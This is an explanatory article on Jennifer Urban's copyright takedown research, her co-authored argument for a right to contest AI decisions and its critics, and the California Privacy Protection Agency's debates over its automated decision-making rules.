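# Jennifer Urban, the right to contest AI decisions, and California's rules on automated decision-making

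## Who is Jennifer Urban, and what had she studied before she became a regulator?

Jennifer M. Urban is a clinical professor of law at the University of California, Berkeley, and the first chair of the board of the California Privacy Protection Agency, which writes and enforces the state's rules on how businesses use personal information. Her work, first as a scholar and then as a regulator, bears on what people can do when an automated system gets a decision about them wrong. "The Right to Contest AI" (2021), which she wrote with the law professor Margot Kaminski, argues that people should be able to contest significant decisions that AI makes about them, which means challenging a decision before someone who can change it. In July 2025, while Urban was chair, the agency adopted rules on automated decision-making technology. Businesses must comply with them by 1 January 2027.

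Urban earned a biology degree at Cornell and then a law degree at Berkeley. The California Attorney General's *California Officials Announce California Privacy Protection Agency Board Appointments* (2021) lists the jobs she held up to that year. She practised at Venture Law Group in 2000 and 2001, and from 2002 held several posts at Berkeley, where she was the first fellow of the Samuelson Law, Technology & Public Policy Clinic. In a law school clinic, students work for real clients under a professor's supervision. She was founding director of a similar clinic at the University of Southern California from 2004 to 2009, and during that period she also ran Stanford's Cyberlaw Clinic for a time. She has been back at Berkeley since 2009.

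Governor Gavin Newsom appointed Urban to chair the California Privacy Protection Agency's new board in March 2021. The post pays $100 a day, and she has kept her professorship. The agency's *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2026) for 5 and 6 November still lists her as chairperson.

### How a copyright takedown works

Urban's main empirical research before 2021 dealt with copyright, and in particular with a procedure that lets one private party get another's material off the internet without going to court. Congress created it in section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Online platforms feared lawsuits over whatever their users posted, and copyright owners wanted something cheaper and quicker than suing. The compromise shields a platform from liability for its users' infringement, on several conditions, of which the best known is that it follows these steps:

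1. The copyright owner, or an agent, sends the platform a notice that names the work and points to the alleged copy. Carpou (2016), in *Robots, Pirates, and the Rise of the Automated Takedown Regime*, lists the other formal parts, among them a statement of good-faith belief that nobody authorised the use. The sender swears under penalty of perjury only to having authority to act for the owner. The accusation itself carries no such oath.
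2. The platform removes the material, or blocks access to it, "expeditiously". It usually does this before the person who posted it has had any chance to answer.
3. If the platform hosts the material, it tells that person, who may send a counter-notice disputing the claim. The platform forwards the counter-notice, with the person's name and address, to the complainant.
4. The complainant can now sue, in which case the material stays down. If no suit comes, the platform restores the material between ten and fourteen business days after the counter-notice.

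The law does provide an appeal, but Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) point out in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* that several features weaken it. A user who loses a copyright case can owe up to $150,000 per work, while the sender of a false notice owes only the damages the user can prove, and only if the sender knew the claim was false. Search engines have no duty to tell anyone they have removed a link, so the owner of the page may never find out.

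### What Urban and her colleagues found

Urban had first tried to measure the system in 2006, with Laura Quilter. They read 876 takedown notices from 2002 to 2005, most of which people had written and sent individually. Nearly a tenth failed the statute's formal requirements, and another 31% raised serious questions about the copyright claim. According to *The Rise of Robo Notice* (Karaganis and Urban, 2015), Google's search service received fewer than 100 takedown requests in 2009 and 345 million in 2014. Large copyright owners had started using software, often through specialist firms, to search the web for their titles and send notices automatically.

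The 2016 report, which Urban wrote with Joe Karaganis of Columbia University's American Assembly and Brianna Schofield of the Berkeley clinic, contains three studies. For the first, the team confidentially surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen platforms and notice senders. The other two used notices from Lumen, a public archive to which a few companies voluntarily send the notices they receive. The team collected everything from May to October 2013, a total of 108,331,663 requests, each a claim against a particular item, usually a link. The team and a group of Berkeley law students read and coded two random samples by hand. One came from the whole set and in practice consisted of requests to Google Web Search. The other came only from requests to Google Image Search.

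| | Web Search sample | Image Search sample |
|---|---|---|
| Requests coded | 1,826 | 1,732 |
| Typical sender | Agent of a large entertainment company, using software | Individual or small business |
| Requests of questionable validity | 28.4% | 70.2% (36.8% without one prolific sender) |
| Work or material poorly identified, or other formal defect | 15.4% | 2.9%* |
| Possible fair use | 7.3% | 11.6%* |
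| Complaint not really about copyright | 2.3% | 15.1%* |

*Share of requests after setting aside the prolific sender. The 2.9% covers only failure to identify the material.

"Questionable" means that a reviewer saw a reason to look harder, and many of these requests may have been valid. Nobody can tell from a link and a title, for instance, whether something is fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying for purposes such as comment or teaching. A firmer figure is that in 4.2% of the Web Search requests, the material plainly was not the work in question. That scales up to about 4.5 million requests in six months (the margin of error allows anything from 2 to 7 million). The software seems to have matched on keywords. A request on behalf of the singer Usher targeted a film called *The House of Usher*, and one for the HBO series *Girls* targeted an episode of *New Girl*. Some senders were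 still asking Google to remove links to the file-sharing site Megaupload well into 2014, two years after it had shut down.

All the requests in the Web Search sample appeared to be automated, and 95.4% came through a Google programme for trusted bulk senders. Automated sending encouraged platforms to automate how they handled notices. Most platforms in the interviews still received few notices and had people read them, but those that received hundreds of thousands or millions no longer read most of them. Four services said they removed everything they were asked to remove. One provider with a careful review board described rejecting a notice as "betting the company".

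The Image Search requests, most of which people seem to have sent by hand, were worse than the automated ones. More than half came from a single European woman, called "Ella Miller" in the report, who was trying to remove writing she considered defamatory or harassing, which copyright law does not cover. Even without hers, more than a third of the requests looked doubtful. Involving a person helps if that person knows the law and has some reason to apply it.

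### The appeal that hardly anyone used

Objections were rare despite error on this scale. Only one of the platforms and copyright owners interviewed reported more than a handful of counter-notices a year, and many reported none, including services that handled thousands of notices. One copyright owner had sent Google nearly 9,000 notices over two years and received seven counter-notices. Two followed the owner's clerical errors, and five came from Russian or Ukrainian torrent sites whose operators knew nobody would sue them in those countries.

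The platforms gave several explanations. Users knew little copyright law and found the notices frightening. To object, they had to give their name and address to an opponent who might then sue them. Some platforms removed material within minutes, but restoring it took weeks, which was too long for a campaign video or a small shop. Some platforms were also reluctant to encourage objections because they worried about liability if they restored material.

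Urban and colleagues concluded that the counter-notice gives only the appearance of due process, the principle that people are owed notice, reasons and a hearing when a decision seriously affects them. They looked for clear notice of the accusation, a realistic chance to respond (preferably before anything happens) and an unbiased person to decide, and found that the procedure fell short on all three. They proposed, among other things, requiring accusers to swear to the accusation itself, ending the ten-day wait, and making it easier to claim damages from people who send bogus notices.

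Madigan and Hartline (2016), in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Notice and Takedown Debate*, called the report a policy piece passed off as independent research. Some of their criticisms are sound. Nearly all the quantitative data concerns one company's search engine, and Urban and colleagues themselves say this rules out generalising to other services. Google also helped to pay for the work through a gift to the American Assembly, though Urban and colleagues say no funder influenced it or saw results in advance. The samples contained no counter-notices, but this is weak evidence that appeals go unused, since search engines need not tell anyone about a removal. The claim therefore rests on the interviews, and Madigan and Hartline are right that these are few and anonymous. They add that a user who sends no counter-notice has not been denied the chance to send one, and that a copyright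 owner who receives one must choose between an expensive lawsuit and letting the material return.

Their criticism of the error figures is less convincing. They argue that Google can't have had much trouble finding the material, because it complied with 97.5% of requests overall. But platforms told the researchers that they remove material when in doubt, which would produce a high removal rate whether the notices were good or bad. In the Image Search data, Google removed 58.8% of the links, although 70.2% of requests were questionable. If those two figures cover the same requests, at least 29% of requests were questionable but still succeeded.

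The main numbers have held up reasonably well since. *Takedown in two worlds* (Urban, Schofield and Karaganis, 2017), a peer-reviewed version of the two sample studies, put the questionable share at 31% for Web Search and 70% for Image Search. The team also answered its critics at length that year, and a Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) review of takedown research found the answer persuasive.

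Congress had already written a right to contest into copyright law, with deadlines and a duty to restore material, but people barely used it. A right to contest AI decisions could face some of the same obstacles: people may not know that a decision has happened or understand its basis, they may wait too long for a remedy, and they may have to appeal to a company that finds it safer to leave things as they are. Fear of being sued was also a large part of the problem in copyright, but someone who appeals against a rejected loan application does not risk a $150,000 judgment. Madigan and Hartline also objected that the US Constitution's guarantee of due process restrains governments and not private firms. That is correct, so any right to contest a business's decisions has to come from a statute or a regulation.

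### The privacy law and the agency

California's statute is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, or CCPA. Alastair Mactaggart, who had worked in real estate development, led a ballot campaign that resulted in its passage. Among other things, the law lets people tell a business to stop selling their personal information and to delete it. Mactaggart then wrote and sponsored Proposition 24, which voters approved in November 2020. It strengthened the CCPA and created the agency to write and enforce rules under the law. The attorney general kept a separate power to bring civil cases.

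A five-member board governs the agency, which is also called CalPrivacy. In 2021 the governor chose two members, including the chair, and the attorney general, the Senate's leadership and the speaker of the Assembly chose one each. According to CalPrivacy, Newsom appointed two of the current members, Urban and Jill Hamer, a former privacy executive. The Senate appointed Drew Liebert, a lawyer on the legislature's staff for many years, and the speaker appointed Nicole Ozer, who spent two decades working on technology and civil liberties at the ACLU of Northern California. Mactaggart, who was behind both of the privacy laws the board applies, therefore holds the attorney general's seat.

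The board sets policy and hires the executive director, while CalPrivacy's executive staff run daily operations. In rulemaking, staff bring proposals to a public meeting, people get up to three minutes each to comment, and the board decides whether to advance a draft to the formal process. According to CalPrivacy's *Board decisions*, staff also investigate and bring enforcement cases, and the board decides the outcome. Urban runs the meetings but holds one of five seats, so she cannot write a rule alone. This matters when comparing the agency's rules with her scholarship. Still, one item on the November 2026 agenda, staff recommendations for "Reducing Friction in the Exercise of Privacy Rights", could have come out of the takedown research.

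The agency also has a general duty to cooperate with authorities that enforce privacy and data-processing laws in other countries. This duty can cover AI systems that process personal information, but CalPrivacy lists no foreign agreement or membership specific to AI in its account of its work.

The agency's executive director, Tom Kemp, leaves in December 2026. He is a technology entrepreneur whom the board named to the post in March 2025 (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025). Smalley (2026) reports in *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* that more than 600,000 Californians now use the deletion platform launched under him, which lets them send one request to data brokers by pressing a button. Asking for deletion is much simpler than disputing a decision, but the number of users suggests that people will use a privacy right when it takes almost no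 effort. Kemp's successor will arrive just as businesses have to start complying with the rules on automated decisions.

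## What does "The Right to Contest AI" argue, and does the argument hold?

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) ask what appeal rights people should have when AI makes a decision about them. They start from the long-standing rule-of-law principle that people can challenge decisions that seriously affect them. By 2021, governments and companies were using algorithms to distribute welfare benefits, hire and fire, remove online posts and keep people in prison, and it was unclear whether people would still be able to challenge those decisions.

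American proposals of the time mostly left out a right to contest. They relied on systemic governance, which regulates an AI system as a whole through measures such as audits and impact assessments. These measures may reduce the number of bad decisions, but they don't help a person who has already received one. Other jurisdictions had gone further. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) combines systemic governance with individual rights, Brazil's 2018 data protection law lets people request a review of automated decisions, and Canada's privacy commissioner recommended a right to contest in November 2020.

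Kaminski and Urban then extend the argument from government to business. They do not need to dispute that constitutional due process binds only government, because they rely on the reasons people give for due process, which they find can also justify a right against private firms. A person wrongly rejected for a job by a company's software has much the same interest in an explanation and a hearing as a person wrongly denied a benefit by a state agency.

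*The Right to Contest AI* builds on earlier work. Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* had already described how automation undermines government hearings, because people get no meaningful notice and hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is right. Kaminski's earlier article, *Binary Governance*, sorts the reasons for regulating algorithms into three groups: protecting human dignity and autonomy, checking that an algorithm's reasoning is legitimate, and preventing error and bias. Kaminski argued that no single approach can deal with all three, and proposed combining individual due process rights with systemic regulation.

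The 2021 article reaches the same conclusion. Its abstract first argues for an individual right "instead" of systemic governance, then immediately changes this to "or really, in addition". The correction matters because several of the objections below are much stronger against a right that replaces audits than against one that supplements them.

Legislatures can extend the right to contest decisions from government to business, as Congress did for credit cards in 1974, but whether they should is a harder question. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, offers further reasons to do so: people have few alternatives to the organisations that decide on jobs, credit and housing, and challenges reveal errors those organisations would otherwise miss. The first reason seems stronger, because a firm that profits from finding its own errors shouldn't need a law to make it look for them.

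### Four types of contestation scheme

Kaminski and Urban use two axes to classify the many forms a right to contest can take in practice. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) sets out their definitions.

The first axis runs from rules to standards. Under a contestation rule, lawmakers or regulators set the details in advance, such as what notice people get, how they must complain and how long each side has. A contestation standard "merely states that there is a right to contest" and leaves the details to later decision-makers, who may be private companies.

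The other axis runs from procedure to substance. Procedural contestation gives people a process for challenging a decision but doesn't necessarily define what would make the decision wrong. Substantive contestation also defines those grounds. Combining the two axes gives four types: procedural rules, substantive rules, procedural standards and substantive standards.

The article illustrates the types with four existing schemes. Applying the definitions to each shows what the differences amount to.

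The copyright takedown statute specifies what notices must contain and sets the deadlines, so it is a rule. It is also largely procedural, since the platform never has to decide whether the user was right. Urban's earlier research found that hardly anyone used the counter-notice, so detailed rules are not enough to make a right usable.

**Credit-card billing disputes.** The Fair Credit Billing Act is a 1974 amendment to the Truth in Lending Act. According to the law firm Troutman (2024), Congress designed it to let consumers dispute accounting problems with their card companies, and a creditor that fails to follow the procedure can face civil liability. Redo's *The Fair Credit Billing Act, and your warning*, a guide for merchants, gives the timetable:

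1. The consumer has 60 days from the first statement showing the error to notify the card issuer.
2. The issuer must acknowledge the notice within 30 days.
3. It must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and in no more than 90 days.

This is again a rule, but it also states the consumer's ground for a dispute, a billing error. The consumer can go to the card issuer without contacting the merchant first. A loan applicant usually has no such third party and must appeal to the lender that turned them down.

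The right to be forgotten lets people demand that search engines leave certain information about them out of search results, as the Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2014. The information stays online, so Solove, in *The Limitations of Privacy Rights*, calls this a right to obscurity rather than deletion. It looks like a substantive standard, since people have a claim to a particular outcome but much of the procedure is unspecified. WILMap, a Stanford project on the legal liability of online intermediaries, has suggested that Europe borrow formal requirements for requests from American takedown law, so that people can submit a usable request on the first try.

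*Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) documents what companies have done with this freedom. The GDPR sets a general deadline of one month for replies, but regulators have penalised companies for making requests difficult. Some gave out email addresses that did not work. Groupon and Twitter demanded national identity documents that they had not required when people opened accounts, and Spain's regulator fined Google for making people fill in a questionnaire before they could apply. In another 78 cases, regulators found that organisations had mishandled the legal exemptions that allow them to refuse requests, and Google has received four fines for this.

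**GDPR Article 22**, the fourth scheme, is the only one written for automated decisions. It gives people a right to contest them but doesn't set out a detailed procedure or list the grounds for a challenge, which makes it a procedural standard. When Kaminski and Urban wrote, regulators had given no meaningful guidance on how the right should work.

Part IV of the article draws design advice from these comparisons. A scheme should include meaningful notice, an explanation of the decision, an opportunity for human review and a way to correct wrong or unjust outcomes. Kaminski and Urban think contestation is pointless without an explanation. The takedown and right-to-be-forgotten records also suggest that someone outside the company should monitor how it treats people who complain.

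### What Article 22 grants

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, Article 22(3) gives the person the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

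Scholars read the first part in different ways. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, describes it as an opt-out from automated decisions, so each person would have to object. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) treats it as a general prohibition with exceptions, though it acknowledges that a right to object is a possible reading. The choice makes a large practical difference because under a prohibition a company must have a justification before it automates a decision, even if nobody complains.

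The word "solely" is the bigger limitation. If an employee sees a score and makes the final decision, the company can argue that Article 22 does not apply. Yet such a decision may be harder to challenge than a fully automated one because, as *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out, the person challenging it has to understand both the model's recommendation and what the employee did with it.

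The EU's top court closed part of this gap in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, named after a German credit bureau. According to Stewart, the court held that automated scoring is itself a "decision" under Article 22. This makes it harder for a scoring company to argue that it only supplies a number and the bank decides. The court did not say whether people may test the system that scored them.

Lawmakers may make further changes. Longform reports that the European Commission has proposed reforming the GDPR through a package called the Digital Omnibus. For now, the right to contest remains "barely articulated", a phrase *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* takes from Kaminski and Urban.

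### Would human review make decisions worse?

In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, the University of Chicago law professor Aziz Huq argues that an individual appeal to a human can do harm. He first cites research, going back to a 1954 paper by the psychologist Paul Meehl, which shows that adding human review to even a simple statistical tool tends to produce more mistakes.

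He also worries about who appeals. Suppose an algorithm predicts students' exam grades and favours wealthy schools. Wealthier families are more likely to appeal, including against low grades that were correct, and some of those appeals will succeed. Nobody appeals against a grade that is too high. Appeals could therefore increase the total number of errors and shift more of them onto poorer students.

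Huq prefers a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, enforced by a mandatory audit or an ombudsman. Auditors would look at how many errors a system makes, who bears them and whether better technology is available. His 2020 article reaches a similar conclusion after rejecting four possible justifications for a general right to a human decision. That article covers only government decisions, so it does not directly answer Kaminski and Urban's case for a right against businesses.

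The accuracy point is weaker than it seems because an appeal can bring in information the machine didn't have, such as proof that a debt belongs to someone else. A reviewer who second-guesses a prediction using the same file may well make it less accurate, but Huq himself grants that humans can respond to new information in a way that machines cannot.

Huq's main example also supports both sides. Michigan's MiDAS system flagged 40,195 unemployment claims as fraudulent between 2013 and 2015, and about 85% of those flags were wrong. When humans worked with the system, about 44% of the accusations were false. That is still terrible, as Huq says, but it is roughly half the machine's rate. An audit could have led the state to switch off the system much earlier, but clearing the roughly 34,000 people it had already wrongly accused would have required some further process.

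His worry about who appeals is harder to dismiss. Few people contest copyright takedowns, and if as few contest AI decisions, those who do are unlikely to be representative of everyone with a good claim.

Kaminski and Urban can answer part of this. They propose keeping systemic governance, so auditors could still look for errors that nobody appeals. They also recognise that any human reviewer may trust machines too much and be biased against challenges. And accuracy is only one of their reasons for wanting a right to contest. If people are owed a hearing out of respect, a somewhat higher error rate is not a decisive reason to deny them one. But a hearing that mostly helps the well-off is also hard to defend as a matter of respect, so the scheme would need to be cheap and simple enough for others to use.

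### Can individuals carry the load?

Daniel Solove criticises privacy rights in general, writing that they "do not scale." To control what happens to their data, people would have to deal repeatedly with hundreds or thousands of organisations, which he argues is too much to expect of individuals. He adds that people lack the expertise to judge the risks, and that what one person reveals affects what companies can infer about others.

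The problem of numbers is less serious for contestation than for most of the rights he discusses. People don't have to contest every use of their data, only decisions such as being refused a job or a loan, which they have an obvious reason to care about. Lack of expertise is still a serious problem, because an applicant can spot the wrong income on a form but has little chance of discovering that a model gives income too much weight. Even if the applicant wins, the company may correct that one file and keep using the same model for everybody else.

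Solove proposes adding structural duties to rights. For example, a law that lets people correct their records should also make organisations responsible for keeping those records accurate. This is close to what Kaminski and Urban propose, and Solove still calls rights an important component of regulation. The disagreement is mostly about how much weight to give rights. Solove sees them as having at most a supporting role, while Kaminski has written that they are necessary but not sufficient, and that they play a significant part in data protection whether or not they succeed for the individuals who use them. For example, one person's claim can bring a practice before a court, whose interpretation then applies to others.

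Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) give a related reason for keeping both. They define contestability as the ability to challenge a decision effectively, and note that challenges can expose systemic errors and so help an organisation improve its system. But unless somebody collects the complaints and looks for patterns, a successful appeal corrects only one decision.

### Is an explanation enough?

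Matthew Stewart, an independent researcher, agrees that people should be able to contest AI decisions but doubts that explanations make this possible. Someone who learns that a lender refused them because of "insufficient credit history" still cannot check the assessment, compare it with other applicants' assessments, or find out what would have changed the result.

Stewart collected 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions, covering 19 countries and the years 2012 to 2025. Stewart coded each case by how much the challengers could find out about the system, and counted it as a success if it ended in a judgment for them, a court order, a formal regulatory finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

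| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Ongoing | Success rate, resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

All six failures with full access to evidence were American claims against online platforms. The claims failed because a federal law, Section 230, shields platforms from liability for what users post. The only success without access came in California in 2021, when the state's unemployment agency reversed mass account lockouts after a public outcry. The quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference, since all four cases with a detailed explanation but no access to evidence failed.

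These numbers can't show that access causes success. As Stewart explains at length, lawyers avoid cases they can't prove, and challengers with a strong case are more likely both to obtain evidence and to win. In borderline cases, Stewart also recorded "partial" access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, and "none" if their claims stayed general. People who can make specific claims are more likely to win anyway, so the link between access and success comes partly from the coding. One person did all the coding, only 11 cases without access had ended, and the counts differ slightly between the paper's tables.

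The cases are also very different from an ordinary appeal. Government agencies or well-funded public interest groups brought 85 of the 120 resolved cases, and they had access to evidence in every case they brought. The study therefore provides little evidence about what happens when someone writes to a lender on their own. It still makes the general point more plausible, because a lone applicant has far less power to obtain evidence than a government agency.

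Stewart proposes letting people test the system themselves. After an adverse decision, they would have 30 days to request access to an interface where they could try up to 50 variations of their information. Stewart imagines a 58-year-old job applicant, Maria, whom a hiring tool scores at 0.42. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71, above the pass mark of 0.60. She still knows nothing about the model's internals, but the employer now has to explain why her graduation year mattered.

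Kaminski and Urban wrote five years before this study and do not answer it directly, but they do warn that poor notice and transparency would make meaningful challenges impossible. Stewart's argument therefore counts more against a design that offers only an explanation than against the right itself. Another possible remedy is to shift the burden of proof. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues that the operator should have to show that a decision was fair, which would help people who don't have time to run 50 tests or don't know what to test for.

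The case for supplementing systemic governance with an individual right to contest decisions therefore holds despite these criticisms, but the right in Article 22 looks inadequate on its own. People also need evidence they can use, and regulators need to look for the mistakes that nobody contests.

### Who has taken up the article?

The article won a scholarship award at Colorado Law in 2022, according to Kaminski's CV, and researchers outside law now cite it. *From Stem to Stern* (2024), on contestability across the chain of companies that build and use an AI system, cites it alongside work on how people interact with computers. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* builds partly on the article's four types, then argues that researchers should pay more attention to what happens inside organisations, including whether staff feel able to challenge or reject a system.

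Computer scientists and philosophers have focused on explanations. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* argues that explanations from current technical tools do not satisfy the GDPR's right to contest. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* cites Kaminski and Urban among those who treat contestability as an important goal of explanation, but says few scholars have specified what an explanation must contain for someone to contest a decision with it.

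## How were California's rules made, and why were they narrowed?

Proposition 24 added a sentence to the CCPA that requires the agency to write rules on people's rights to get information about a business's use of ADMT and to opt out of that use, including when the business uses it for profiling. Profiling means using automated processing to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their health or their performance at work. The sentence doesn't define ADMT or list the decisions the rules should cover. It also leaves open whether the rules apply when software recommends a decision and an employee makes it.

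Alastair Mactaggart, the board member who wrote Proposition 24, thought the agency was basing far too much regulation on the measure's language about automated decisions. He told the board on 8 November 2024 that the agency was taking "10 lines in a 60 page bill" and trying to "backwards regulate AI", according to the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) transcript. He said the language came from Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing, and that he had intended it to have the same reach.

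Urban replied that, as she understood it, the drafters had deliberately left "solely" out of the California law. She also didn't want "a situation where you could just pretend there's a person there" to escape the rules. The wording supports her reading, since the sentence lacks the word "solely" and voters approved the text rather than its sponsor's intentions. But leaving the word out doesn't settle how much an employee must contribute before a decision stops being automated, and the board argued about that until 2025.

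### Drafts and votes

| Date | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2023 | Staff present a first draft on ADMT | Discussion |
| 8 March 2024 | Board lets staff prepare the paperwork for formal rulemaking | 3–2: Urban, Vinhcent Le and Jeffrey Worthe for, Mactaggart and Lydia de la Torre against |
| 8 November 2024 | Board begins formal rulemaking | 4–1, Mactaggart against |
| May 2025 | Board sends a much narrower text out for comment | |
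| 24 July 2025 | Board adopts the rules | 5–0 |
| September 2025 | California's Office of Administrative Law approves them | |

De la Torre explained in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Transcription of Recorded Public Meeting* (2023) that the first ADMT text came from staff. De la Torre and Le sat on the subcommittee for the new rules. Urban was not a member and did not write the drafts.

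By March 2024, staff had already narrowed that text (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2024 transcript). ADMT now meant technology that made a decision, replaced human decision-making or "substantially facilitated" it, meaning that its output was a key factor in the human's decision. For example, a score would count if a reviewer used it as a primary factor. Calculators and spreadsheets would be excluded unless a business used them to get around the rules, such as by writing a formula to choose which employees to fire.

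Staff also added the human appeal exception. A business would not have to offer an opt-out from a significant decision if people could appeal to a qualified reviewer, who would consider information they submitted and could overturn the decision. This appeal resembles the right Kaminski and Urban had proposed, except that a business could choose to offer it instead of an opt-out.

Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to the exchange because someone who opts out only has to state a preference, while someone who appeals has to persuade an employee of a business that "likely does not want to grant their case". She added that people tend to accept a system's output even when it is clearly wrong. Le saw more value in appeals. He later gave the example of a job applicant who is rejected by tracking software and then explains that a qualification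 should count as three years' experience.

### Mactaggart's case against the drafts

Mactaggart mainly objected that the definition covered almost all software. At the November meeting he gave as examples a barbershop's booking system, a school's reminder about a missing transcript and Excel's Solver function, which he dated to 1990. He accepted that software that gets a woman fired by predicting a pregnancy is "creepy" and bad, but he thought the drafts went far beyond such cases.

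He had a separate legal objection to the risk assessments. The CCPA requires them when processing poses a significant risk to privacy or security. He argued that automation doesn't inherently pose such a risk and might even protect privacy, because no employee would be looking through people's data. He said that Ashkan Soltani, then the agency's executive director, had once worked for him as a consultant and had persuaded him to keep specific technologies out of that part of the law. He also doubted that the agency could review tens of thousands of assessments.

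He also thought the opt-out was unworkable. A guest could ask a hotel to book a room without using its booking software, and the hotel would need an appeals process to refuse. He wanted to limit the right to cases where a business had denied someone an essential service, such as a loan, and to remove it wherever a human was materially involved. He said Colorado's privacy law already took a similar approach.

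Some of these examples were exaggerated. Philip Laird, the agency's general counsel, told him that several would fall outside the rules, and staff had explained in March that the rules covered only software that played "a very meaningful role" in a significant decision. But the draft also covered decisions about "access to" essential goods and services, and nobody could say exactly what that included. Le agreed that the phrase was too broad and said he didn't want a risk assessment for a hotel reservation.

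Mactaggart had some sympathy for people turned down by a machine. He told the board that an airline's credit card programme had recently rejected him by form letter, and that he had wondered how to contact someone and find out why. He disagreed with Urban mostly about how many decisions the rules should cover.

De la Torre, who also voted no in March 2024, worried that constant notices about automated systems would become "wallpaper". She thought it unwise to go ahead without Mactaggart, who wrote the law, especially if the agency had to defend its rules in court. Worthe answered that the board needed outside opinions more than agreement at that stage, and that the vote should be 5–0 later, when the board adopted the rules.

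### Urban's answers

Mactaggart said in March 2024 that the discussion had moved from privacy to making society fairer. Urban answered that the CCPA is about personal information, which has "no valence" by itself, and that the risk to privacy comes "when something happens with that information". On this view, a lender that misuses someone's data to refuse a loan has harmed their privacy, even if it never leaked the data.

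This is a reasonable argument for regulating automated decisions through privacy law, but it doesn't show where privacy law should stop, because most systems that make decisions about people use personal information. Urban did not claim to have settled the matter, and called Mactaggart's position and Le's broader one "reasonable positions". She opened a public session on ADMT on 22 May 2024 by describing its subject as "important issues that affect all Californians", according to the transcript (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2024).

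In March she also said that the technologies were "devilishly difficult" to define, and that it made little sense to judge the definition of ADMT alone because it was "caged within all of the other requirements". She also had the opposite worry from Mactaggart's. The new draft seemed to have "more loopholes than it did last time", and she did not want the rules to "become a dead letter" by missing the technology that affects people's lives.

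In November Urban stressed the agency's legal duty to write rules. "This is a question of us being mandated to do it," she said, and she reminded the board that somebody had already sued it for being late. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, identified the lawsuit as the agency's dispute with the California Chamber of Commerce. Mactaggart called the threat of lawsuits a red herring because much narrower rules would also satisfy the law. He was right that a duty to write rules does not require broad ones, but Urban was mainly answering people who wanted the agency to start again or wait for the legislature.

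Urban and Laird gave different reasons for not narrowing the draft before the formal process began. Urban said that formal rulemaking was the real opportunity for changes, and that she had been surprised by how much the agency's first set of rules was revised. Laird said that changing the draft beforehand would mean redoing the economic assessment and sending it back to the state's Department of Finance for another 60 to 90 days, while changes made after the process began would need only a shorter update.

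Le had said openly in March that it was easier to publish a draft that might be too broad and then cut it, because industry comments most and adding requirements later would raise the estimated cost. Urban found this persuasive as a matter of process. Mactaggart was not reassured, because he had heard for a year that changes would come later. Le's approach made some narrowing likely from the start, so the first drafts are a poor guide to what a majority would have adopted.

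### What the board cut

The formal comment period ran from 22 November 2024 to 19 February 2025. Laird told the board in April that the agency had received 630 submissions, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) transcript. About 430 appeared to come from a letter-writing campaign by consumers who supported the draft ADMT rules. About 165 came from industry and 13 from civil society organisations. Staff asked the board to decide six major issues. The agency had until November 2025 to send finished rules to the state.

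The board made most of its cuts in the text it released that May. The adopted rules were largely the same, as IAPP reported in July.

| | March 2024 draft | Adopted rules |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the technology | Replaces or "substantially facilitates" human decision-making | Replaces or "substantially replaces" it |
| Significant decisions | Finance, housing, education, employment, healthcare, insurance, criminal justice, essential goods and services | Finance, housing, education, employment, healthcare |
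| Behavioural advertising | Opt-out, including from a firm's targeted ads to its own customers | No ADMT opt-out |
| Profiling in public places | Covered by the ADMT rules | Removed |
| Training ADMT on personal information | Opt-out | No opt-out, though some uses need a risk assessment |
| "Artificial intelligence" | Defined in the text | Term removed |

The change to the definition probably matters most. Under the March 2024 draft, the rules could cover a manager who relied heavily on a score. They no longer do if the manager knows how to interpret the score, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Mactaggart got most of what he asked for, because real human involvement takes a decision outside the ADMT rules. At least as written, the conditions also meet Urban's objection to a person who is there only for show.

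An outsider may struggle to tell whether a manager actually weighed the other information. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports warned in March 2024 that companies often say their tools merely assist, whether or not that is true. She cited research finding that similar wording had hampered compliance with New York City's law on bias in hiring software. Gedye was criticising the phrase "substantially facilitates", but her point applies more strongly to "substantially replaces".

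Board members and staff had explained their thinking on several of these points during the earlier debates:

- **Human involvement.** Staff said in March 2024 that they were looking for a middle ground, having heard that the definition was both too broad and too narrow. Le said he had asked industry for better wording for three years and had rarely received any.
- **Essential goods and services.** Mactaggart asked in November whether an airline ticket or a dating app was essential. Le agreed that the rules should concentrate on important, high-risk decisions.
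- **Behavioural advertising.** Businesses argued that voters had never agreed to restrict a company's ads to its own customers, and Le said he was "responsive to that". He was also hearing more public concern about healthcare, housing and jobs.
- **Artificial intelligence.** Mactaggart found this definition as overbroad as the one for ADMT. Le complained that people kept confusing the rules with regulation of generative AI, which they were not about.

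Cost was a reason to narrow the whole package. After reading the first economic assessment, which put the cost to businesses at $3.5 billion, Le said he imagined the board would have to "narrow it some". Urban was less troubled, saying "It costs what it costs to have regulations" and arguing that the assessment gave the board a likely upper limit to work down from.

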